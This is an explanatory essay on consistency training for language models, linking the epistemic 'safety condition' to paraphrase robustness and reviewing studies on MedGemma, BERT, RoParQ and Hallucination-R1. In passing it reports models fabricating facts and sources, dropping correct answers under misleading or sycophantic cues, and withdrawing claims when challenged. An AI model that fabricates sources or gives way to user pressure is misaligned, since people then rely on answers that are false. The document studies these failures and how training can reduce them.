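# Consistency training and the safety of model answers: whether stable answers amount to knowledge

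## What makes an answer safe, and what consistency training does

Language models often answer a question correctly when it is put one way and wrongly when it is put another. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a model which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. Every time they sampled it, the model correctly answered Marcelo Viana. It dropped that answer when the question followed messages from other agents who agreed on Jacob Palis. Rewording a question can also lead a model to answer wrongly. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a question that the small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered "Greek" in its original wording. The model then gave two different wrong answers to two rewordings that kept the question's meaning.

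Consistency training is any training that pushes a model to give similar outputs, or to have similar internal states, on related inputs or samples. Its appeal is easy to see: a right answer that survives every rewording no longer looks like an accident. The trouble is that a wrong answer can survive every rewording too. Philosophers have worked for decades on a neighboring problem, the difference between knowing something and being right by luck. One of their proposals, the safety condition, helps to say what a correct answer lacks when a change of phrasing is enough to overturn it. ("Safety" here means safety from error and has nothing to do with whether a model is dangerous.)

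### Safety and veritic luck

Bertrand Russell imagined someone who looks at a clock that reads noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has a true belief and a good reason for it, but does not know the time, because they would have formed a false belief if they had looked a few minutes earlier or later. Under the safety condition, a person knows something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely.

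The main defenders of the safety condition are Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* sets out how their versions differ. Sosa's 1999 version requires that if the person were to believe the proposition, it would be true. Williamson says that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Pritchard uses possible worlds, which are ways things might have gone, and counts them as nearer the less they differ from how things did go. He requires the belief to stay true in most of the nearby worlds, and in all of the very close ones, in which the person forms it in the same way. So Pritchard tolerates a few errors in nearby worlds that aren't very close, while Sosa and Williamson tolerate none in any close world. The choice of version could therefore decide whether a model that gets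 one rewording in fifty wrong knows the answer.

All three hold fixed the way the person came to the belief, though what counts as "the same way" is disputed. Safety also differs from an older condition, sensitivity. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) defines a belief as safe if it is true in all the closest worlds in which the agent holds it. A belief is sensitive if the agent does not hold it in the closest worlds in which it is false. Rewording a question can provide some evidence about safety, but little about sensitivity. Finding out what a model would have answered if someone other than Viana had held the post would presumably require changing the training data.

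Safety rules out what Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, calls veritic luck. A belief is true by veritic luck if, formed in the same way, it could easily have been false. In his example, you believe that your national lottery ticket has lost only because the odds against it are so long. Your belief is true, and the same reasoning would almost always give a true belief. Pritchard argues that you still do not know that you lost, since you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen slightly differently. Reading the result in a respected newspaper does give you knowledge, because the newspaper takes care to print the right numbers and could not easily have misled you. The contrast is meant to hold even if newspapers misprint results more often than any one ticket wins, because on this view how easily an error could have happened is a different question from how probable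 it is.

### Pritchard's case against generative AI

The same article, published in *Synthese* in August 2026, applies the distinction to generative AI. Pritchard grants that such systems are reliable in a purely statistical sense, meaning that their output is very likely to be accurate, but he denies that they are safe. He compares them to a parachute that nobody should trust, even though it opens 99 percent of the time, because a design flaw makes it nearly fail on every pull of the cord.

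His evidence that models resemble this parachute is the kind of errors they make. They fabricate facts and even invent sources to support them. Systems that describe pictures can go from an accurate description to a hopeless one after pixel changes that no human would notice. When a user objects to a fabrication, the model usually withdraws it at once, which to Pritchard looks like neither confusion nor deceit. He calls this "epistemic indifference", a phrase he takes from Johan Fredrikzon. Training has made models accurate by default, because they imitate how an expert would reply, but the imitation can also easily produce falsehoods, and in surprising places. Since knowledge requires safety, Pritchard concludes that people can't gain it by simply trusting generative AI, though they can still learn things with its help if they check what it tells them.

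I̶n̶deed the argument is stronger about the source as a whole than about any single answer.

 

A parachute with a design flaw could easily fail on any jump, whereas a model's errors may be concentrated in some questions and absent from others. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, found a pattern of this sort. They asked seven models, in nine set-ups, for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each request in 32 ways. Answers were more consistent for more famous people, with a correlation of 0.72 across the set-ups between consistency and the logarithm of the person's Wikipedia page views. GPT-4 correctly gave Steve Jobs's birth date as 24 February 1955 all 32 times. Pritchard could reply that a user who merely trusts the model cannot tell which kind of question they have asked. That seems correct, but it concerns the safety of the user's belief, and the model's answer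 might be safe even when the user's belief is not.

Pritchard also writes that if developers can solve the problems that make generative AI an unsafe source, people could trust it the way they trust a good instrument. He doesn't name a technique for doing this, but consistency training is an obvious candidate because it is aimed directly at how easily an answer changes.

The safety condition is about beliefs, and it is disputed whether models have any. Pritchard denies that generative AI has beliefs, because it does not understand what it produces. Jacomy and Borra count as a "belief" anything that a model's output asserts as true, without claiming anything about inner experience. The effect of rewording does not depend on who is right. Here, a safe answer is a correct answer that could not easily have been wrong, given how the model produced it, whether or not it expresses a belief.

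### From nearby possibilities to rewordings

It is an assumption that rewordings can stand in for nearby possibilities. This is plausible because the user could easily have phrased the question differently, but nobody has shown that the rewordings researchers happen to test are the possibilities that matter for safety.

With that granted, the idea takes little notation. Let $q_0$ be the original question and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ rewordings that keep its meaning. Let $m(q_i)$ be the model's answer to version $i$, and let $a$ be the true answer, which is the same throughout because every version asks the same thing. An answer is stable across these versions if

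$$m(q_0) = m(q_1) = \dots = m(q_k),$$

and safe across them if

$$m(q_0) = m(q_1) = \dots = m(q_k) = a.$$

The second line is the same as the first, but with the truth added at the end. An answer is therefore safe across rewordings when it is both stable and true. A test that only compares a model's answers with one another can show that they are stable but not that they are true.

The second line departs from the exact wording of the philosophers' definition, which covers only worlds in which the agent believes the same proposition. Rewording a question does not change who held an office in 2012, so "Viana held the post" is true in every version. Under the philosophers' definition, the answer would therefore count as safe whatever the model said in reply to the other versions. Pritchard faces a similar difficulty with mathematics, whose truths hold in every possible world. According to the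 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he responds by requiring that the same way of forming beliefs would not easily have led to a different belief that is false. The second line applies this requirement by counting a wrong answer to any version against safety.

An answer can be stable or fragile, and the answer to the original question can be right or wrong. That gives four combinations.

| | Right on the original question | Wrong on the original question |
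|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Safe: the right answer in every version | The same wrong answer in every version |
| **Fragile** | Right by luck: another version gets a wrong answer | Wrong, but another version gets a different answer, perhaps the right one |

GPT-4 on Steve Jobs belongs at the top left, and the "Greek" question at the bottom left. The top right is well populated. In Jacomy and Borra's test the model Falcon-7B gave perfectly consistent birth dates for 20 people, and 19 of the dates were wrong. For the bottom right they offer the singer Jon Micah Sumrall. ChatGPT gave his birth date as October 1977, then December 1977, then dates in 1978, 1979 and May 1980, while Wikipedia has 13 October 1980. (There the variation came largely from asking again, not from rewording.)

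Fragile right answers are common. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions, with random sampling switched off so that only the wording could change the answer. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 76.3 percent of the questions they used from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, but only 58.5 percent in every wording. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the figures were 38.3 and 25.0 percent. Nearly a quarter of its right answers on TruthfulQA, and about a third on SimpleQA, therefore failed in at least one rewording. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check that the rewordings kept their meaning in 92 to 98 percent of cases, so there may have been some bad paraphrases, but too few to explain gaps of this size. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5 failed at least one of five rewordings on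 12 to 26 percent of the questions it had first got right. They had rewarded their rewording generator for making models fail, so the rate for ordinary rewordings is probably lower.

Overall accuracy hides most changes in individual answers. For the small model Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues compared the original answers with the majority verdict across rewordings. Accuracy was 16.9 percent for both, but the verdict differed on 23 percent of questions, with gains and losses canceling out. Agreement rates have the opposite weakness, since repeated errors raise them. *SecJev* (2026), a study of models that make security decisions, found that answers agreed in 95 to 98 percent of 1,400 reworded pairs. It also measures how often both answers are correct, which distinguishes consistently correct decisions from repeated mistakes.

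How stable an answer looks also depends on what the tester varies. Xu and colleagues collected 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8 percent, a weakness that repeated sampling had not revealed. It is less clear whether the drop shows that the answers were unsafe. Several speakers agreeing on a name is some evidence for it, and a well-informed person might waver as well. Whether a group of misleading speakers counts as a nearby possibility presumably depends on where the model is used.

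A right answer that stays the same when the question is reworded may still be lucky. Jacomy and Borra hold that perfect consistency is enough to rule out luck, so that GPT-4 knows when Steve Jobs was born. But in their own data, Falcon-7B was perfectly consistent about 20 people's birth dates and right about only one. By their rule it knows that date, yet the success seems lucky, since the same behavior produced 19 errors. A stronger condition, global safety, would exclude this case because it requires the same method to yield true answers to similar questions too. Xu and colleagues measure something close to this by multiplying how often a model gets the target question right by its average success (a geometric mean) on related facts. Among questions that Qwen3-30B had answered with perfect consistency, accuracy under pressure from other agents fell by 17.6 percent in the high-scoring group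 and 28.8 percent in the low-scoring group.

### How consistency training works

A language model computes its output from billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. The training procedure compares the model's output with a target and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse by some chosen standard. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Usually the target is a piece of text, and the loss is large when the model gives that text a low probability. The target may be an answer that a person has verified, or a pseudo-label, which is taken from the model's own output.

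Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, put the general aim of consistency training into one formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[\,d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling an answer, such as two wordings. The term $f_\theta$ stands for either the output or the internal state of a model with parameters $\theta$ in each case. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two results are, and the loss is the average of this distance over inputs and pairs of versions, written $\mathbb{E}$.

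This formula does not include the true answer $a$. The loss is zero for a model that answers every question correctly, but also for one that gives each question a fixed wrong answer or one that replies "I don't know" to everything. Training collapses when it ends in a useless solution like the last two. Africa and Mani say explicitly that consistency is not the same as correctness. Methods fall into three families according to what, if anything, they add to the formula to keep the model near the truth.

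One family of methods, called paraphrase augmentation, trains a model on known answers to reworded questions. Yu and colleagues took questions with verified answers, generated rewordings, discarded those that changed the meaning, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give the verified answer to each one. The loss does not compare outputs with each other. It pushes the model toward consistent answers because every rewording has the same target, and toward true ones because that target is verified. (Africa and Mani reserve "consistency training" for methods that need no such labels; the wider sense includes this family.) On test questions from the same dataset, the share that the model got right in every rewording rose from 6.1 to 16.9 percent, while the share it got right in at least one fell from 38.3 to 35.4 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from making the model more consistent on questions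 it could already get right in some wording, and the number of questions it got wrong in every rewording also rose.

A second approach builds the comparison into training as a consistency loss. It often uses a clean prompt, which is a question on its own, and a wrapped prompt, which adds an irrelevant cue. One of Africa and Mani's clean prompts asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. In the wrapped version, the user says they think it is 14 and asks whether that is right. Activation consistency training penalizes the distance between the model's internal states on the two prompts, holding the clean one fixed as the reference. Bias-augmented consistency training samples an answer to the clean prompt and trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. Its target is a pseudo-label, so it resembles the remaining family, but its effect comes from pairing the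 prompts. Both methods push the model's wrapped answer toward its clean answer, even when the clean answer is wrong.

The remaining family of methods trains the model on a selection of its own answers. In one version, the model produces three answers, and Africa and Mani keep the one to which it assigns the highest average probability. In another, they keep an answer only if it agrees with the answer the model gives in a different format, such as step-by-step reasoning. Other researchers use the majority answer, the one the model gives most often. They all then apply ordinary fine-tuning on the selected answers. This training favors true answers only to the extent that the selection does. Suppose a model gives the right answer in four samples out of ten and the same wrong answer in the other six. Training on the majority answer then makes the wrong answer stable, so the model always gets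 wrong a question it used to get right sometimes, by luck.

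## A medical image model trained to answer rephrased questions alike

MedGemma-4B is a Google model with four billion parameters that answers questions about medical images. Shown a chest X-ray, it very confidently answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs), but leaned toward no on "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tried to remove such disagreements through training. They first trained only for matching answers to rephrased questions. When that failed, they added the correct answers to the training, so their study separates the effects of the two fairly cleanly.

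They measure how far the model leans one way by its margin, the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no":

$$m = \log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}$$

The model answers "yes" when the margin is positive and "no" when it is negative. In the example, the margin for the first wording was 8.75, which means the model gave "yes" about 6,300 times the probability of "no". The margin for the second wording was −0.625, which made "no" nearly twice as probable as "yes".

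An answer flips when a rewording turns yes into no or no into yes. The flip rate is the share of questions with at least one flip, so it depends on how many rewordings each question has. In *PSF-Med*, the paper behind the benchmark that supplied the questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found that MedGemma-4B flipped on 12.4 percent of questions with three rewordings and 18.2 percent of those with five.

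They also traced part of the cause to one internal feature of the model. Formal wordings such as "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" strongly activate this feature and push the model toward answering no, while casual ones like "Big heart?" barely activate it. When they canceled the change in that feature, 23 of 158 flipped answers went back to what they had been. A right answer that depends on how formally a doctor words the question is a clear case of veritic luck.

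### Training on agreement alone

The consistency loss compares the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" under the original wording, $P$, with those under a rewording, $P'$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. That measure gives different results depending on which set comes first, so the symmetric version adds up both directions (some versions then halve the sum):

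$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P') + \mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,P), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P') = \sum_{y} P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P'(y)}$$

With only two possible answers, this simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (p - p')(m - m'),$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of "yes" and $m$ and $m'$ are the margins. For the pleural effusion example the loss is about 0.65 × 9.375, or 6.1. It is zero when the two wordings get identical probabilities.

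Sadanandan and Behzadan expected the model to settle on the correct answers as it became more consistent. Instead, after one pass through the training data, it answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Accuracy fell from 84 percent to about 50 percent, the same as chance, because "Yes" was the right answer to half of the questions.

Like the general formula for consistency training, this one leaves out the true answer, so it doesn't rule out a model that always answers "Yes". Swapping "yes" and "no" everywhere changes the sign of both brackets but not their product, so a model that reads every X-ray correctly has the same loss as one that always gives the opposite answer.

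That explains why training could end in a constant answer, but not why it did. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that a constant answer is easier to learn because the model no longer has to understand the image or the question. A more specific possible explanation, based on the formula, is that a general push toward "yes" can remove nearly all the loss on every pair at once, whereas learning that "effusion" and "pleural fluid" mean the same thing helps only with questions about effusion. In the example, adding 10 to both margins makes them 18.75 and 9.375. They are as far apart as before, but both probabilities of "yes" are now so close to 1 that the loss drops from 6.1 to less than 0.001. A push toward "no" would work just as well. This is only a guess about what happened inside MedGemma.

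Sadanandan and Behzadan call the collapse a fundamental limitation of training for self-consistency without correct answers. That seems true of the loss, but training with it doesn't always lead to collapse. In *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) trained the language model T0 with only a consistency loss, and its accuracy rose on 9 of 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 percentage points. They knew that the loss "is minimized at collapse" and took precautions, including LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA can't be enough by itself to prevent collapse, since the MedGemma run used it too.

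Their other precaution was to stop in time. They tracked Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that compares the observed agreement between wordings, $\bar{P}$, with the agreement one would expect by chance, $\bar{P}_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

If 95 percent of all answers are "yes", two wordings will agree about 90 percent of the time by chance, which kappa discounts. A steady fall in kappa is therefore a warning sign that the model is drifting toward one answer. But kappa is also calculated without the correct answers, so it stays the same if every "yes" and "no" are swapped. It can show that a model still distinguishes between inputs, but not that it does so correctly. Accuracy presumably rose because T0 was already right more often than not on some tasks, so training for agreement moved its inconsistent answers toward the right one. The largest gain was also on the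 dataset that Zhou and colleagues had used to choose their training settings.

### Putting the correct answers back

Consistency losses were originally meant to supplement training on known answers. They come from semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few examples with known answers, or labels, and many without. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila (2016) passed each picture through a network twice, with different random disturbances, and penalized the difference between the two outputs. They also applied an ordinary loss to the labeled pictures. With 500 labeled photographs of house numbers, this cut the error rate from about 35 to 7 percent. Laine and Aila phased in the consistency term slowly, because otherwise the network easily got stuck in a "degenerate solution" that classified nothing usefully.

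Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, applied the idea to text, which they reworded by translating it into French and back. With only 20 labeled film reviews, their model misjudged the sentiment of 4.2 percent of test reviews. Their explanation of why this works also accounts for the collapse. Imagine linking every example to its rewordings, so that the examples fall into separate groups. Consistency training spreads one answer through each group, but it takes at least one labeled example in the group to determine which answer that should be. If group $i$ contains a share $P_i$ of all examples and there are $m$ labeled ones (here $m$ is a count, not a margin), the chance that the method cannot infer the answer to a new example is

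$$\sum_i P_i (1 - P_i)^m.$$

With no labels, $m$ is zero and the sum is 1: the method can't infer the answer to anything.

Sadanandan and Behzadan put the labels back in. Their combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{acc}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{acc}}$ grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer, and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, is the weight of that term. Answering "Yes" to everything now incurs a heavy penalty on every question whose answer is no. They trained on 500 pairs of wordings from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital, then tested the model on other questions from it and on PadChest, a Spanish collection. Half the questions in each test had the answer yes.

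| Test set | Questions | Flip rate | Average gap between margins | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 158 | 14.6% → 4.4% | 1.63 → 0.33 | 84.2% → 82.3% |
| PadChest | 250 | 13.6% → 7.8% | 1.08 → 0.35 | 66.4% → 69.4% |

The model did not collapse this time. It answered yes to 76 of the Boston questions and no to 82, when the correct answers were 79 of each.

### What 158 questions can establish

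The drop in flips on the Boston questions, from 23 to 7, is unlikely to be due to chance. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a test designed for two separate sets of questions, although both versions of the model answered the same ones. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe a paired analysis for before-and-after comparisons, which looks at the change on each question. Its result would depend on which questions flipped each time, but even in the least favorable case, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 200 times.

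The accuracy figures support much less. The model got 133 of the Boston questions right before training and 130 after, a difference that no pairing of the answers could make statistically significant. That doesn't mean accuracy held steady. The usual 95 percent interval for two separate samples runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 6, and Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals of this type tend to be too narrow on small test sets. The three-point gain on PadChest is equally uncertain, and the fall in flips there is borderline. (Neither 7.8 nor 69.4 percent of 250 is a whole number of questions, so the scores after training presumably leave out a few answers or average several runs.)

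More importantly, the published totals don't show how many answers became safe. If accuracy refers to the original wording, 133 answers were right before training. Since 23 questions flipped, between 110 and 133 answers were right in every wording tested. After training, the number was between 123 and 130, so safe answers may have increased by as many as 20 or decreased by as many as 10. Wrong answers that no rewording changed numbered between 2 and 25 before training and between 21 and 28 after it, so these stable errors may have increased by as many as 26 or decreased by as many as 4.

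*PSF-Med* also reports larger tests, in which tuning raised the model's accuracy on PadChest from 59.0 to 82.1 percent and made it flip less often. This 23-point gain is odd, given that the gain on the balanced sample was only 3 points. In another set of PadChest questions that the same researchers used, 81 percent had the answer yes. If the larger set is similarly lopsided, a model that just says "yes" more often would score much better on it without reading X-rays any better. Another version, with added parameters in all 34 layers of the language model instead of only five, flipped least of all on the Boston X-rays, but its accuracy on PadChest was 40.0 percent, far below the original model's.

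### A stopped clock

When the collapsed model is shown an X-ray of a patient who does have a pleural effusion, it correctly answers "Yes" however the question is worded. By the previous section's test, the answer is safe across rewordings. But the model would have said the same of a healthy patient, so it is right only as Russell's stopped clock is sometimes right. Rewording the question doesn't reveal the fault, just as looking at the clock from another corner of the room doesn't reveal that it has stopped. To find the fault, one has to show the model another X-ray, which is like checking the clock at another time.

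The philosophers' safety condition can handle many such cases because it covers possibilities in which the facts differ, as well as the wording. If the patient could easily have been healthy, the model could easily have been wrong. But a patient who has been ill for months could not easily have been healthy. Ruling out a lucky "Yes" in that case requires something like global safety, which also counts the model's answers about other patients.

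In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked 98 balanced Boston questions with and without the X-ray to test whether the model's answers depended on it. They label an answer "Dangerous" if it stays the same both when the question is reworded and when the image is removed. "Dangerous" answers made up 25.5 percent of the total for the original MedGemma, 58.2 percent after tuning five layers, and 78.6 percent after tuning all 34. The paper describes the training loss as the consistency term only, so these tuned models may not be quite the same as those discussed earlier. On PadChest, 99.6 percent of the five-layer model's "Dangerous" answers were correct, so checking accuracy would not have exposed them.

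The label "Dangerous" is too strong, however. A model that read every X-ray perfectly and answered "no" when it had no image would have half its answers on a balanced test counted as "Dangerous", even though it had read all of them off the X-ray. The share also rises whenever answers become more stable, whether or not the model relies less on the image. The number of answers that stayed the same without the image, stable or not, was 54 of 98 for the original model, 64 after tuning five layers and 79 after tuning all of them. The rise to 79 suggests that the model came to rely more on the question alone. The rise to 64 is weak evidence of this, since much of the jump in the "Dangerous" share from 25.5 to 58.2 percent came from answers that had never depended on the image and had now become stable.

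Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, also tested which parts of the X-ray affect the answer by covering one small patch at a time and recording how far the margin moved. In the original model, 14.8 percent of the total effect came from inside the area that radiologists had marked as showing the finding. This share was 14.7 percent after tuning five layers and 18.0 percent after tuning all of them. Tuning therefore reduced flips with little or no improvement in the use of the relevant anatomy, and no meaningful decline.

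A model can become more consistent without relying less on the image. LLaVA-Rad, another radiology model, gave "Dangerous" answers to 98.5 percent of PadChest questions before consistency tuning and 44.7 percent after it, although its accuracy on that lopsided set also fell, from 82.6 to 61.7 percent. The *PSF-Med* study produced smaller changes in MedGemma without any training, by switching off the feature that responds to formal wording. The model's flip rate fell from 15.6 to 10.8 percent and its accuracy from 78.2 to 76.9 percent. The share of answers that stayed the same without the real image also fell, from 66.4 to 63.1 percent, and swapping in another patient's X-ray changed the answer slightly more often than before.

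## Fine-tuning on reworded questions with known answers

Sadanandan and Behzadan kept MedGemma from collapsing by adding the correct answers to a loss that rewarded agreement. Paraphrase augmentation drops the agreement term and uses only the known answers.

A rewriter, now usually another language model, produces several versions of each question, and a checker throws out those that ask for something else. If $q_{ij}$ is version $j$ of question $i$ and $a_i$ is the known answer, training on the remaining pairs minimizes

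$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}} = -\sum_i \sum_j \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q_{ij}),$$

where $p_\theta(a_i \mid q_{ij})$ is the probability that the model gives to the known answer. This loss comes close to zero only if the model answers every version of every question correctly, which is what it takes for an answer to be safe across rewordings. A model that always says "yes", or that repeats the same mistake in every wording, still has a large loss.

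This method depends on checking that each reworded question keeps its original meaning. Suppose the question "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?" has the answer "Kentucky", and the rewriter turns it into "Where did Abraham Lincoln grow up?" Lincoln grew up mostly in Indiana, so training the model to answer "Kentucky" to the new question would teach it something false.

### An early test with BERT

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the first benchmarks for whether a model states the same fact in different wordings. The benchmark contains 328 ways of expressing 38 relations, such as where a person was born, each with a blank for the model to fill. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but chose Madagascar when the sentence said that he "is native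 to" a place. It also gave a stable but wrong answer, naming Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that the paper prints.

BERT-large got 48.1 percent of the facts right in a standard wording but only 29.5 percent right in every wording. Elazar and colleagues let it choose only from a set of possible answers for each relation, so open questions would presumably have produced more disagreement between wordings. For facts it got wrong in every wording, a pair of wordings produced the same wrong answer 48.1 percent of the time, which matches the accuracy figure by coincidence.

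They then trained the smaller BERT-base with two losses at once. One was the symmetric KL loss that Sadanandan and Behzadan later used on MedGemma. The other came from BERT's ordinary training task, guessing hidden words, applied to the reworded statements. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others.

| Training | Right in standard wording | Agreement between wordings | Right in every wording |
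|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Hidden words only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Hidden words and consistency loss | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
| (Always the most common answer) | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% |

When trained with the consistency loss alone, BERT gave consistent answers to reworded questions far more often, but it was right less often than a program that always gives the most common answer. MedGemma failed in much the same way five years later. Training BERT to guess hidden words in reworded statements is close to paraphrase augmentation, since the hidden words presumably included the correct answers. This training produced 3.6 of the 5.9 points gained on the strictest measure before the consistency loss was added. The gain extended to relations outside the training set, but when Elazar and colleagues then trained the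 model for reading comprehension, it did no better on reworded questions than an ordinary BERT.

### RoParQ and the trouble with measuring spread

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, applied paraphrase augmentation to multiple-choice questions from four public benchmarks, three on general knowledge and one on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded every question after being shown the correct answer and told to keep the meaning. Choi then tested Llama-3.1-8B on the original and both rewordings, with the answer options in eight different orders. A wording passed if the model answered correctly in all eight orders. Choi kept only the questions for which one or two of the three wordings passed, leaving 3,134 general questions and 7,140 mathematical ones, and set aside 15 percent for the final test.

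Choi fine-tuned three small models using LoRA. Each training example contained the original question, a reworded version and an answer, along with instructions to restate the question, check that the same option still fitted, choose it and briefly justify the choice.

Choi describes no separate check that the rewordings kept the questions' meaning, but points to Llama's similar accuracy on all three versions. The accuracies were close on general knowledge, between 77.0 and 79.2 percent. On mathematics, Llama got 59.7 percent right in the original wording and 53.8 percent in Gemini's, so some of those rewordings may have changed the problem or made it harder to follow.

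To score consistency, Choi takes the model's accuracy on each of the three wordings of question $i$ and computes their standard deviation $s_i$, a measure of how far apart they are. The score averages this spread over $n$ questions:

$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)$$

A smaller spread gives a higher score. But a model that answers every wording of every question wrongly has no spread, so it gets an infinite score, the same as a model that is always right. A model that is right in all eight orders on two wordings and in four of the eight on the third has a spread of about 25 percentage points, so it scores far below the model that is always wrong. *UniArk* (2024) had already pointed out that agreement measures ignore accuracy, and added one for agreement among correct answers. Elazar and colleagues used a measure that counts a fact only if the model gets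 it right in every wording, which also avoids the problem because a model that is always wrong scores zero.

The defect affects how one should read Choi's results. The table converts the scores back into the average spread, in percentage points.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
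| Mistral-7B | General | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Before training, Mistral got about a third of the mathematical questions right and Llama nearly three quarters, yet Mistral had the higher consistency score. After training, Llama's consistency score in mathematics rose while its accuracy fell by 5.3 points, and Mistral's score fell while its accuracy rose by 6.1 points. Anyone choosing a training method by this score would prefer the result that made the model worse at mathematics. Choi acknowledges a possible trade-off for Llama. The paper doesn't give the share of questions that each model got right in every wording, so readers can't tell how many answers became safe.

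Two features of the design also make it hard to attribute the gains to the training. Choi tested the fine-tuned models with the longer prompt, which includes instructions to restate the question and check the choice, but apparently tested the original models with a plain one. Some of the improvement could come from the prompt. Choi had also selected the questions because Llama's answers to them varied, so almost any change to Llama would probably make its answers vary less on that set. On general knowledge, Llama's spread did fall much more than Mistral's or Qwen's, which were not used to select the questions.

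### Training on rewordings that cause mistakes

Yu and colleagues publish the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording. They also trained their own rewriter from the small model Qwen2.5-3B. At first they rewarded it for rewordings that kept a question's meaning but differed from one another. Later they added a reward for rewordings that another copy of Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly. A rewording received no reward if a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that the meaning had changed.

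The judge accepted 87.5 percent of the rewriter's first attempts on TruthfulQA. Human annotators looked at 100 of those questions and accepted 83 percent. If the annotators were right, about one in twenty accepted rewordings differs in meaning from the original question. That is too few to ruin the training, but some of the "known" answers used in it are probably wrong.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on reworded questions from SimpleQuestions, a large set of short factual questions. They included questions that the model could not yet answer, so the training could teach it new facts as well as make its answers more consistent on facts it already knew. They then tested it on up to eight rewordings of each test question, written by four rewriters. They did not train it on PopQA, another set of short factual questions.

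| Rewriter for the test | SimpleQuestions: right in every wording | SimpleQuestions: right in at least one | PopQA: right in every wording | PopQA: right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% | 7.9% → 11.1% | 26.2% → 24.1% |
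| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% | 9.2% → 12.9% | 24.5% → 23.0% |

Before training, on DeepSeek's rewordings of SimpleQuestions, the model was right in every wording for about one in seven of the questions it could get right at all. After training, the share was about one in two, so answers that were safe across the wordings tested became about three times as common.

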